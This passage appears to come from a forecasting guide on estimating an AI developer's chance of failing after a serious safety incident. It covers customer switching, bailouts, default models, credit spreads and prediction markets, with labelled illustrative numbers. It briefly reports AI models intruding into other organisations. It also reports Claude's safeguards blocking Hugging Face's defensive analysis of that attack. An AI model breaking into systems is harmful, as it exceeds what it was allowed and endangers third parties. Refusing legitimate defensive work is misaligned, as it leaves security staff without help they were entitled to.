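The best figures on the work of replacing a model come from an October 2026 survey by the technology site VentureBeat, described in Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un*. Of the respondents, 47 percent said their organisation had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Among those organisations, 13 percent found it almost effortless, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra technical work, and 36 percent needed more than a month. In 45 percent of cases, the new model did worse, the application needed partial rebuilding, or the organisation went back to the old model.

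Those answers give a rough idea of how revenue would fall after an incident. Suppose customers who provide half of a developer's revenue decide to leave on the day the news breaks, and they take as long to leave as the organisations in the survey.

| Time since the decision to leave | Customers who have finished switching | Share of total revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | 13% | 7% |
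| A few weeks | 30% | 15% |
| About a month | 64% | 32% |
| Several months | 100% | 50% |

The developer would have a few weeks to change some customers' minds before most of the money was gone. Some customers would take longer to switch than they expected. In a survey by the software company Zapier, 44 percent of businesses used several AI vendors to spread their risk, and 42 percent had contingency plans. But Pipeline reported from the same survey that only 6 percent of leaders could stop using their main vendor without disruption, and 47 percent said at least one key business function would break. Although 89 percent of executives believed they could switch within four weeks, 58 percent of those who had tried reported failure or unexpected effort. Zapier sells tools that connect software from different vendors, so it benefits if businesses worry about depending on one.

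Emergency switches can be faster than planned ones. Bartak (2026), who runs a small software business, estimates in *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change* that he lost one day to a government ban on the model he used and a month to an upgrade he chose to make. A business that has just lost its supplier may accept a rougher replacement than a business trying to improve its product would.

Experts disagree about whether switching costs are high, partly because they are discussing different products. Wang and colleagues think the costs are rising for large companies that have built systems around one model. Ramp's economist calls the cost of switching minimal in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, but his example is a coding tool, which a programmer can swap for another without rebuilding anything. Coding currently matters more for revenue. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent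 of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, according to its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

Contracts do little to slow customers who want to switch developers. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that businesses have told him their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are "not particularly restrictive" and rarely commit them to unusually high spending. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, came from metered use. Customers can cut that spending without canceling anything. A business that pays both developers can move nearly all its work from one to the other and still be counted as a customer of both.

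### A few large customers

How much the departing customers spend matters more than how many leave. Ramp estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. In 2025 two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

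A forecaster can estimate r, the share of revenue lost, by dividing customers into groups and adding up the losses:

r = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + ...

where s is a group's share of revenue and m is the fraction of its spending that it moves elsewhere. If two customers provide 25 percent of revenue and each moves half its work, r is already 12.5 percent before anyone else has reacted. For the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in cash, that would cut the runway from 40 months to 18.

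Large customers may also leave together for reasons unrelated to safety. Ramp's biggest spenders are mostly venture-funded technology, finance and technical-services companies. If an incident frightened investors away from AI, many of these companies would have less money to spend on models, even if they still trusted the developer.

### What customers did in 2026

The table gives the share of businesses using Ramp that paid each developer each month. The figures cover both the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the disclosure that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations.

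| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 suspended |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Intrusions disclosed |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

Anthropic gained 1.4 percentage points in June, the month of the suspension, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). But the suspension was a weak test of customer loyalty. Fable 5 had been on sale only from June 9 to June 12 (Zheng, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, 2026), so few customers can have come to depend on it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Even a month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens (the units of text developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 percent of their spending, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*.

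A developer can grow while the government is acting against it. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* links Anthropic's earlier rise partly to its popularity with consumers during its dispute with the Trump administration. But customers may react differently if officials punish a developer for hurting someone rather than for refusing military uses.

The months after the intrusions are harder to interpret. Neither developer lost paying businesses overall, but growth in token spending by Ramp's businesses slowed from 42 percent in July to 1.5 percent across August and September. Freedom Bunker reported that spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13 percent in September.

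Kharazian blames falling prices, and the total volume of tokens kept rising, which supports him. But the timing would also fit a loss of trust. The volume covers all developers, so some customers may have moved work away from Anthropic without cancelling. Customers had little to gain by leaving OpenAI for Anthropic over safety, because Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions days later.

Hugging Face's response to the break-in shows that a customer can quickly replace a model in an emergency. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. BTPM reported that Hugging Face then used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

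Z.ai publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government order to the developer therefore cannot disable copies customers already have. One of these models, GLM-5.2, came out the day after the Fable 5 order and accepts requests in the format Anthropic's customers use, according to the software company Traefik. Software written for Claude can therefore use it with few changes.

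Hugging Face replaced Anthropic for one task, but it has far more experience running models than most businesses. In June, only 5.8 percent of the businesses buying AI through Ramp used platforms that offer open-weight models. Of those, 93 percent also paid Anthropic, so they had a replacement ready.

### Cloud companies and other partners

The companies that supply a developer's computers or sell its models may also compete with it. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers have their own AI models and could favour them in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity. After an incident, a cloud company could steer worried customers towards its own model without ending its agreement with the developer.

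Some partners could hurt a developer in several ways at once. SpaceX supplies computers to Anthropic and sells a rival model, Grok. It is also one of the few customers that provide a large part of Anthropic's revenue, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A forecaster who treated the losses of a customer, a supplier and a sales partner as independent would underestimate the chance of losing all three together.

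Anthropic's partners Amazon and Alphabet would gain some customers if it collapsed, but they would lose a valuable investment and a very large buyer. After an incident, they are therefore more likely to promote their own models than to cut Anthropic off, unless a regulator forces them to or the incident threatens their own reputation.

### How fast staff can leave

Employees in California are free to join a competitor at once, and in November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff came close to doing so. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

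No safety incident set off that revolt, and nobody knows how many employees would have resigned. They were united behind one leader and had an offer from one employer. After a fatal accident, employees would probably disagree about who was to blame and leave for different companies. The episode shows that a developer could lose most of its staff in less than a week, but not how likely that is after an incident.

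Employees who would forfeit unvested shares by resigning have a reason to stay. If an incident sharply reduces the company's value, those shares are worth less just when competitors are making offers.

A developer's models keep working after its researchers leave, so revenue does not stop immediately. But customers expect frequent improvements. The cloud company Vercel measured use of models through a service that lets programmers choose among many developers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that a typical model's use peaked within four weeks of its release and took about six weeks to fall by half. Vercel's customers switch unusually easily, and many of them move to a newer model from the same developer. If that developer has no researchers left to build one, those customers are likely to move to a competitor.

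### Whether the state needs the developer

Financial regulators already use substitutability to decide which institutions could damage the whole economy by failing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores the largest ones on size, connections to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business and substitutability. Each counts for a fifth of the total. The substitutability score is based on a bank's share of services such as making payments and holding securities for clients. If one bank handles a large part of the world's payments, its customers would struggle to move them all at short notice. Banks with high total scores must hold more capital, but the score does not entitle them to a rescue.

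Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, regulators apply a similar test to technology companies that serve banks and insurers. They consider whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them. A large AI developer would get a mixed result, because most customers have an alternative but the surveys suggest that moving usually takes weeks or months.

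Alternatives also need enough spare capacity. If a developer with a share s of the market closes and its customers want the same amount of service, its rivals have to increase their output by

s / (1 − s)

| Closed developer's share of the market | Increase needed from rivals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 56% | 127% |

Wang and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. To replace it, rivals would have had to more than double their sales to those companies while computing power was scarce. They could rent the computers that OpenAI no longer needed, but that would take time. One bank could replace OpenAI in a few weeks, but if thousands of companies tried to do so in the same month, they might have to wait. The failure of a small developer such as Mistral or Cohere would leave a much smaller gap.

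The government's own needs also matter, but the Pentagon's quick move away from Anthropic's models makes it hard to argue that the military could not manage without a particular developer.

### The chance of a rescue

Trout asks whether the AI industry as a whole is too big to fail. He thinks a rescue would require a disaster severe enough to provoke an emergency response and a government that considers the industry essential to the economy or national security. He considers the risk of such a disaster large enough already, since experts have not ruled out catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He also thinks the industry increasingly looks essential, because administrations of both parties have described it that way.

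The government could help by lending money on easy terms, awarding contracts, containing the accident or paying victims. Trout worries that developers who expect such help will take less care, an effect economists call "charity hazard". He looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little lasting charity. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds, but the government may ultimately have got its money back.

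The argument for expecting a rescue is stronger now than when Trout wrote in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised suppliers well over $1 trillion, and Oracle especially depends on those payments. If either developer stopped paying, the government might worry about lenders, data-centre builders and the stock market as well as users. It might also fear that a foreign company would hire the developer's staff or acquire its technology.

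But Trout asks about a whole industry, while a forecaster usually has to judge one company. A government can consider AI essential and still let a developer fail if two or three other American companies can do its work. Voters may also object to spending public money on a company whose product has just killed people. Trout acknowledges that a bailout is less likely if an accident is likely to provoke a crackdown. The US government's main interventions involving Anthropic in 2026 were restrictions rather than offers of help.

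A rescue after an incident at one developer therefore looks unlikely, except perhaps for OpenAI or Anthropic. A rescue is more plausible if several large developers run short of money at the same time, because then nobody could take over their customers.

Even a successful rescue may end the company. When the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, the Federal Reserve helped finance its sale to JPMorgan Chase. Clients kept their accounts, but Bear Stearns was no longer an independent company. Under the definition used here, a distressed takeover like this counts as a failure.

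A forecaster should therefore estimate the company's survival separately from the service's. Let d be the chance that a developer runs out of money, g the chance that the government then steps in and saves the service, and k the chance that a rescued developer stays independent. Ignoring private buyers,

chance that the service stops = d × (1 − g)

chance that the company fails = d × (1 − g × k)

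If d is 20 percent, g is 50 percent and k is 40 percent, the service has a 10 percent chance of stopping and the company has a 16 percent chance of failing. The possibility of a rescue halves the risk that the service stops but reduces the risk that the company fails by only a fifth.

### When rivals gain and when they suffer

If customers and regulators blame one company for an incident, its rivals gain, as Waymo did after Cruise's suspension, but they suffer too if people blame the technology. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

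Nuclear power is Trout's main example of shared damage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania slowed the growth of the whole American industry. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident.

The kind of fault affects whether an incident is likely to hurt only the developer responsible or its rivals too. Test results and reviews are public, so customers can compare how often chatbots make ordinary mistakes, and a developer with an unreliable product loses business to better ones. But customers have no good way to compare the risk that a model will attack a power grid. After such an attack, they might distrust every developer, and regulators might restrict all of them until they understood the cause.

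Suppose a developer has $40 billion of a $100 billion market. If customers blame only that developer and move 30 percent of their spending with it to rivals, its revenue falls to $28 billion and the rivals' revenue rises from $60 billion to $72 billion. If customers blame AI in general and cut all their AI spending by 20 percent, the developer's revenue falls to $32 billion and the rivals' revenue falls to $48 billion.

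The developer at fault loses less revenue in a backlash against the whole industry than in one against it alone, but it may be just as likely to fail. Its rivals, who are its most likely buyers, would have less money for a takeover. Investors who might have backed a recovery would also be selling their shares in the rest of the industry.

Competitors therefore have a reason to limit the damage. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and uses pressure from other operators to improve safety. The leading AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still far from playing that role.

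## Working out an estimate step by step

A forecaster can combine capital, legal exposure and substitutability in one calculation. It divides incidents by severity, estimates the chance of failure at each severity, and weights each chance by how likely that severity is:

P(F|I) = sum over s of P(s|I) × P(F|s)

Here F is the developer's failure within the chosen window, I is a serious safety incident, and s is its severity. P(s|I) is the share of serious incidents that reach severity s, and P(F|s) is the developer's chance of failing after an incident that reaches that severity.

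### Two invented developers

The example covers 24 months and two invented companies, a well-funded one that sells several products and a small one with a single chatbot. It groups near misses with incidents whose harm was contained. Every input is illustrative, because no record of AI incidents is large enough to supply real values.

| Severity | Share of incidents | Well-funded developer: chance of failure | Adds to total | Small developer: chance of failure | Adds to total |
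|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained harm | 80% | 1% | 0.8 points | 15% | 12.0 points |
| Grave harm | 18% | 10% | 1.8 points | 60% | 10.8 points |
| Harm exceeding assets | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points | 95% | 1.9 points |
| All incidents | 100% | | **3.8%** | | **24.7%** |

If the baseline risk over the same 24 months is 1 percent for the well-funded developer and 12 percent for the small one, their excess risks are 2.8 and 12.7 percentage points, respectively.

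Contained harm makes up a smaller share of the excess than of the total. It accounts for nearly half of the small developer's total risk, but most of that is baseline risk. It adds only 0.8 × (15 − 12), or 2.4 points, to the excess, while grave harm adds 8.6. For the well-funded developer, contained harm adds nothing to the excess, because the company's chance of failing stays at 1 percent afterwards.

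### Where the inputs come from

A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular company could start from the Beta estimate for a suitable reference class, then adjust it after learning about the company's finances, legal position and customers.

Suppose the small developer has $90 million in cash and $5 million in monthly revenue, and loses $3 million a month. Its runway is 30 months. A contained incident could close it through a long halt order on its only product, which the forecaster puts at 3 percent. If there is no such order, there is a 40 percent chance that damages and lost customers use up the cash within 24 months. If they do, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody provides more. The chance of failure is then

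0.03 + 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.146, or about 15%

After grave harm, all three numbers rise. With a 25 percent chance of a fatal halt order, an 80 percent chance of needing money and a 60 percent chance of not finding it, the result is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.61, or about 60%

Legal exposure determines the chance of a halt order and the size of the damages. Substitutability largely determines how many customers leave, and so whether the company runs out of cash. It also affects how long a halt order lasts, since a government that needs the product has a reason to lift the order quickly. Capital determines how much the company can lose before it needs help, and how willing investors are to give that help.

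The well-funded developer has $100 billion in cash and $6 billion in monthly revenue, and loses $1 billion a month. It can pay for most grave accidents. Its 10 percent chance of failing after one comes mainly from the possibility that customers leave while its computing bills stay the same.

A company could survive harm larger than its assets in several ways. The courts might take longer than 24 months to award damages, the company might reorganise under Chapter 11 and come out independent, or the state or a large supplier might help. These are real possibilities for the well-funded developer, so its chance of failure is 60 percent and not close to 100. The small developer has few such options, because its customers can find another chatbot within days.

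The example assumes the same split of incidents by severity for both developers. This makes them easy to compare, but it is unrealistic because a $200 million judgment would exceed everything the small developer owns and would cost the larger one about a day's revenue. If harm exceeded the small developer's assets in 10 percent of incidents instead of 2 percent, and the share with contained harm fell by the same 8 percentage points, its total risk would rise from 24.7 to 31.1 percent.

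### Which inputs matter most

One way to see how much each input affects the estimate is to halve and double it while holding the others fixed. In the table below, each chance of failure stays between the baseline and 100 percent, and when the share of more serious incidents changes, the share of contained-harm incidents changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input halved and doubled | Well-funded developer's total | Small developer's total |
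|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure after contained harm | 3.8% to 4.6% | 22.3% to 36.7% |
| Chance of failure after grave harm | 2.9% to 5.6% | 19.3% to 31.9% |
| Chance of failure after harm exceeding assets | 3.2% to 4.6% | 23.8% to 24.8% |
| Share of incidents with grave harm | 3.0% to 5.4% | 20.7% to 32.8% |
| Share of incidents exceeding assets | 3.2% to 5.0% | 23.9% to 26.3% |

The estimate for the small developer depends most on whether it can survive an ordinary, contained incident, so a forecaster with limited time should research its cash and investors rather than catastrophic scenarios. For the well-funded developer, what happens after grave harm matters most.

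Halving and doubling every input, however, ignores that some are more uncertain than others. The 2 percent share for harm exceeding assets is the least certain, because no AI developer has yet caused such harm. If the true share were 10 percent, the well-funded developer's risk would more than double, to 8.5 percent, a larger change than any other input in the table produces.

### Why multiplying survival chances misleads

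Multiplying the chances of surviving each threat (lack of money, legal action and the loss of customers) gives the overall chance of survival only if the threats are independent, which they rarely are after an incident. At Arthur Andersen, one scandal endangered the firm's licences, drove away clients and deterred the rivals that might have bought it.

The shortcut can overstate the risk. Suppose 80 percent of incidents stay mild, and each threat then has a 2 percent chance of destroying the company. In the other 20 percent, each threat has a 50 percent chance. Averaged over all incidents, each threat has an 11.6 percent chance, and multiplying the survival chances gives

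1 − 0.884³ = 31%

The correct figure is 22 percent:

0.8 × (1 − 0.98³) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 22%

The shortcut is too high because the threats tend to strike in the same incidents, and a company can fail only once.

It can also understate the risk if the forecaster decides that the developer could survive any one of the threats alone. For example, a developer might be able to withstand one large shock but not two, and face three possible shocks, each with a 20 percent chance. If the shocks are independent, the developer fails about 10 percent of the time. If they always occur together, it fails 20 percent of the time.

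The scenario calculation avoids most of this problem because it uses the chance of failure from all causes at a given severity. Some dependence remains among incidents of the same severity. The calculation for the small developer accounted for this by taking the threats in order, so the 30 percent was the chance that a company which had already lost customers and spent its cash would find no funding.

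### Merton's default model

The remaining methods serve as cross-checks because they use different information. The economist Robert Merton's 1974 model of corporate default uses only a company's debt, the value of its assets, and how much that value fluctuates. In the model, all the debt falls due on one date, and the company defaults if its assets are then worth less than the debt. Otherwise, the shareholders pay the debt and keep the rest.

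The "distance to default" measures how many standard deviations the assets would have to fall short of their expected path for that to happen:

DD = [ln(V/D) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

V is the value of the assets, D the debt, μ the expected yearly growth of the assets, σ their yearly volatility and T the time in years. The chance of default is N(−DD), where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

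For a developer with assets of $900 billion, debt of $100 billion, volatility of 60 percent and no expected growth, the one-year distance is

DD = [ln(9) − 0.18] / 0.6 = 3.36

which gives a default chance of about 0.04 percent. If an incident halves the value of the assets and raises volatility to 90 percent, the distance falls to 1.22 and the chance rises to about 11 percent.

| Assets | Volatility | Default within 1 year | Default within 2 years |
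|---|---|---|---|
| $900bn | 60% | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| $450bn | 60% | 1.4% | 9% |
| $900bn | 90% | 2.3% | 14% |
| $450bn | 90% | 11% | 29% |

In this example, volatility matters at least as much as the loss of value. A forecaster who lowers V after an incident but keeps the old σ will get an estimate that is much too low.

Nobody can observe V or σ directly. Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, describe how analysts infer them from the share price. In the model, owning the shares is equivalent to holding an option to buy the company's assets for the amount of its debt, so the standard option-pricing formula links V and σ to the shares' total value and volatility. A simpler version estimates V by adding the market value of the shares to the debt. For D, Bharath and Shumway used the debt due within a year plus half of the long-term debt.

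They tested both versions on American companies from 1980 to 2003, a sample with 1,449 defaults. Each quarter they ranked the companies by estimated risk. With the simple version, the riskiest tenth contained 65.8 percent of the companies that went on to default, slightly more than the 64.9 percent with the other version. Their later paper, *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (2008), concluded that the form of the equation is useful but that other variables improve the forecast.

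The model is better at ranking companies than at estimating their actual chance of default, as *Robustness of distance to default* also notes. According to the teaching text *KMV distance to default*, N(−DD) consistently underestimates default rates, partly because extreme falls in value are more common than the normal distribution allows. The 0.04 percent estimate is therefore too low. In its commercial version of the model, Moody's replaces the normal distribution with the default rates of past companies.

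Among the leading developers that are not part of a larger group, only Anthropic has a public share price. It listed in November 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to do so. A few weeks of trading is too short a period to measure its volatility reliably. The larger difficulty is deciding what to count as debt. Suppose volatility is 60 percent and all its shares are worth about $1.5 trillion, which is their value at the IPO price, calculated from the founders' stakes that The Korea Times reported. If D includes only the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic must pay on its commitments within 12 months, the one-year default chance is below 0.001 percent. Adding half of the remaining $825 billion in commitments, as Bharath and Shumway would do with long-term debt, raises it to about 2 percent.

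Neither treatment is quite right, because the commitments are not loans but many are hard to cancel. For a developer like this, the model is mainly useful for comparing the risk before and after an incident, using the same definition of debt both times.

Share prices may also leave out some of the risk of an incident. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure news about AI risks and tested whether shares more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, and Shen could not get a usable measure of AI safety failures from the articles. The study looked for risks that affect many companies at once, so investors may still react strongly to an accident at one developer.

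### Credit spreads

Lenders also put a price on the risk of default. In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if a named company fails to pay its debts. Market reports give the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a spread of 300 costs $3 a year for every $100 of debt.

If sellers only wanted to break even, the fee would equal the yearly chance of default times the loss. Lenders usually recover part of their money, so the loss is 1 minus the recovery rate. Rearranging gives

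yearly default risk ≈ spread / (1 − recovery)

With a spread of 3 percent and a recovery rate of 40 percent, the result is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5 percent a year.

This overstates the real chance, because sellers want more than to break even. They want extra because defaults tend to come in bad years, when losses hurt investors most, and because the contracts may be hard to sell. Suppose the true chance of default is 2 percent a year. The expected loss is 1.2 percent, and if sellers want another 1.8 percent for taking the risk, the spread is 3 percent. The formula then gives 5 percent, two and a half times the true figure. The textbook chapter *The Merton model* calls such probabilities "pricing weights" to distinguish them from real-world default frequencies.

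The table applies the formula to spreads from autumn 2026, assuming 40 percent recovery. Most of the spreads come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market report. Meta's comes from KSL's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?*, and SpaceX's from Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns*.

| Company | Role in AI | Spread | Implied yearly risk | Implied 24-month risk |
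|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Owns Google and Waymo | 0.94% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Meta | Develops its own models | 1.05% | 1.8% | 3% |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | 2.67% | 4.4% | 9% |
| Oracle | Supplies computing to OpenAI | 3.56% | 5.9% | 12% |
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | 5.01% | 8.4% | 16% |
| CoreWeave | Operates data centres for AI companies | 13.14% | 21.9% | 39% |

The dates differ by up to six weeks, and the spread for SpaceX has risen since late October. Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*, reported new records for both companies on November 28.

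The swaps provide no direct check on OpenAI or Anthropic, which have raised money mainly by selling shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company hopes to borrow, according to The Korea Times. The spreads on Oracle and SoftBank give an indirect signal about OpenAI, because both companies would suffer if it could not pay its bills, but they also reflect the two companies' own debts.

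A parent company's spread may not reflect the failure of its AI unit at all. Alphabet, for example, could close Waymo without missing a payment to any lender. Spreads may not reflect distressed takeovers either. KSL notes that when UBS took over the collapsing bank Credit Suisse in 2023, the committee that rules on credit default swaps decided that the takeover did not trigger a payout. Conversely, a developer that reorganises in Chapter 11 and stays independent has defaulted but has not failed under the definition used here.

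Even a large company's swaps may trade fewer than ten times a day, so a single deal can move the price. A rising spread can also weaken a company by prompting investors to sell its bonds and demand more interest on new ones. SpaceX paid up to 6.65 percent on its first bonds, and Hoffman (2026) reported in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* that part of the company's next $40 billion of borrowing would cost as much as 8.75 percent.

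### Prediction markets and expert forecasts

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of roughly 9 percent. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 traders on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, put the chance of bankruptcy "by 2027" at 9 percent each for OpenAI and Anthropic and 3 percent for the AI search company Perplexity.

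A forecaster should give these prices little weight. "By 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. If it means the end of 2026, a 9 percent chance that Anthropic goes bankrupt in about five weeks is hard to reconcile with its cash, which would cover even a very large liability. Such prices may also reflect very little money. Orrery's *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI contract expiring on December 31, 2026 stood at 5 percent in May. PolymarketScan's undated page *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027* shows the same contract at 2.9 percent, with only $10,713 traded since it opened.

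Low market prices also tend to overstate the probability of bankruptcy. Anyone who thinks bankruptcy is impossible can buy the contract that pays if it doesn't happen, but has to tie up the money until the deadline. If safe investments pay 5 percent over that period and the market pays no interest, the buyer will offer at most about 95 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1. The bankruptcy contract can then stay near 5 cents even if everyone thinks bankruptcy is impossible.

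Contracts on a developer that has had no recent incident measure a different quantity from P(F|I). If the well-funded developer in the example had a 30 percent chance of a serious incident at the start of the period, its total chance of failure would be

0.3 × 3.8% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.8%

A market price of 2 percent would therefore be consistent with the estimate of 3.8 percent after an incident.

CoreWeave, which has both kinds of price, shows why the two estimates must cover the same period. Traders on Polymarket gave it a 21 percent chance of announcing bankruptcy by the end of 2027, while its swaps, which cover five years, implied a chance of default above 70 percent, according to Thomas in *CoreWeave Eyes $4.5B Loan, but Bankruptcy Odds Rise to 21%*. At the yearly risk of 21.9 percent in the table, the chance of default within the 13 months covered by the Polymarket bet is about 24 percent,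 close to the traders' figure. The estimates differ more over longer periods. Protos reported a 28 percent chance of bankruptcy by 2029, while the same yearly risk gives about 40 percent by the start of that year. Part of the remaining gap comes from the extra fee that swap sellers want, and part arises because a company can default without going bankrupt.

Some markets come closer to the definition of failure used here. Manifold's *OpenAI collapses or gets acquired before IPO?* covers insolvency, closure and takeovers, but it also pays out if OpenAI is bought at a good price or withdraws its listing. Traders use play money. One copy of the page shows a 32 percent chance and another, with more trading, shows 5 percent, a difference that reflects the number of traders more than OpenAI's prospects.

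Experts can be asked the exact question, because the forecaster chooses the wording. It helps to ask several people for each input, using the same time window and definition of failure, before they see one another's answers. Lawyers can estimate the chance of a halt order, and lenders the chance of new funding. If one expert says 5 percent and another says 45, the average describes neither view. It is more useful to find the assumption they disagree on, such as whether a parent company would keep funding the developer, and calculate the result both ways.

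Expert judgements about AI developers also go out of date quickly, as Trout's 2025 view of Anthropic's finances did. He had expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not at all, and thought the threshold was hard to predict.

### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test checks whether a company would survive a given bad event. Bank managers tend to choose events that their bank can survive, so supervisors use reverse stress tests, which start with the failure and work backward to what would have to happen to cause it.

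The runway formula makes this easy. A developer runs out of cash within 24 months if

L + 24rR > C − 24b

where the letters have the same meanings as before. For the small developer, in millions of dollars, this becomes

L + 120r > 18

The developer runs out of money if it loses more than 15 percent of its revenue or owes more than $18 million. A 10 percent loss of revenue and a $6 million settlement together would bring it to that limit. An ordinary lawsuit and a few weeks of bad publicity could cause losses of that size. The 40 percent chance of needing money in the earlier calculation is the forecaster's estimate of how often a contained incident would push the developer past the limit.

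For the well-funded developer, in billions, the condition is

L + 144r > 76

To fail, the developer would have to lose more than half its revenue or owe $76 billion. But if computing contracts raise its costs by an average of $2 billion a month over the period, losing a fifth of its revenue or owing $28 billion would be enough. A forecaster who listed only fines and lawsuits would miss this weakness.

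A developer can fail without running out of cash, so the forecaster should also work backwards from a closure by the owner, a distressed sale and a permanent ban on the main product, listing the events that would lead to each. This reverse stress test shows which combinations of events need a probability and whether the scenario calculation has left any out, but it doesn't provide the probabilities themselves.

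### Updating after an incident

In the first days after an incident, the most important unknown is how serious the harm is. Companies' first accounts are poor evidence, since those from Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic were all incomplete. Until the facts are clear, the forecaster should give some weight to every level of severity and update the weights with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the harm were that severe.

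Suppose a regulator opens an emergency investigation within a week. The forecaster thinks this would happen after 10 percent of contained incidents, 60 percent of grave ones and 90 percent of those whose costs exceed the developer's assets.

| Severity | Weight before | Chance of an investigation | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained harm | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | 39% |
| Grave harm | 18% | 60% | 0.108 | 52% |
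| Harm exceeding assets | 2% | 90% | 0.018 | 9% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.206, gives the updated weights. The well-funded developer's chance of failure rises from 3.8 to 11 percent, and the small developer's from 24.7 to 46 percent. Once investigators have established the severity, the weights are no longer needed. If the harm is grave but the company can pay for it, the estimates are 10 percent for the well-funded developer and 60 percent for the small one.

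Market prices move faster than official findings, but the first move is often wrong. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a market tracking the company's expected value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A forecaster who cut the estimate to match would have had to reverse it that week. Share prices, credit spreads and prediction markets respond to the same news, so moves in all three on the same day are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

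Over the following weeks, forecasters should shift their attention from the harm to how customers, officials and investors react. For customers who pay by use, usage data are more informative than cancellations.

| Period | Signal | What to change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Confirmed deaths or injuries, or a corrected account from the company | Severity weights |
| First days | A halt order, and which products it covers | Chance of failure at each severity |
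| First weeks | Large customers moving work to a rival | Share of revenue lost |
| First weeks | Officials setting clear conditions for lifting an order | Expected length of the halt |
| First weeks | An insurer disputing the claim | Immediate liability |
| First months | A completed or failed funding round | Chance of finding new money |
| First months | Suppliers agreeing to delay bills | Monthly loss |
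| First months | New claimants, and early rulings on causation | Future damages |

Credit spreads are also worth following over these months because they respond to legal risk. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record in early November 2026 as investors began to worry again about tighter AI regulation, according to Yicai's *在科技股引发的信贷下滑中，SpaceX违约风险创历史新高* (2026). A rise that affects every AI company is mostly a change in the baseline, so only the amount by which a developer's spread rises more than those of similar companies is evidence about the incident.

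Surviving for a while lowers the risk less than one might expect. If F(t) is the chance of failing by month t, the chance that a developer still alive at month t fails by month 24 is

[F(24) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

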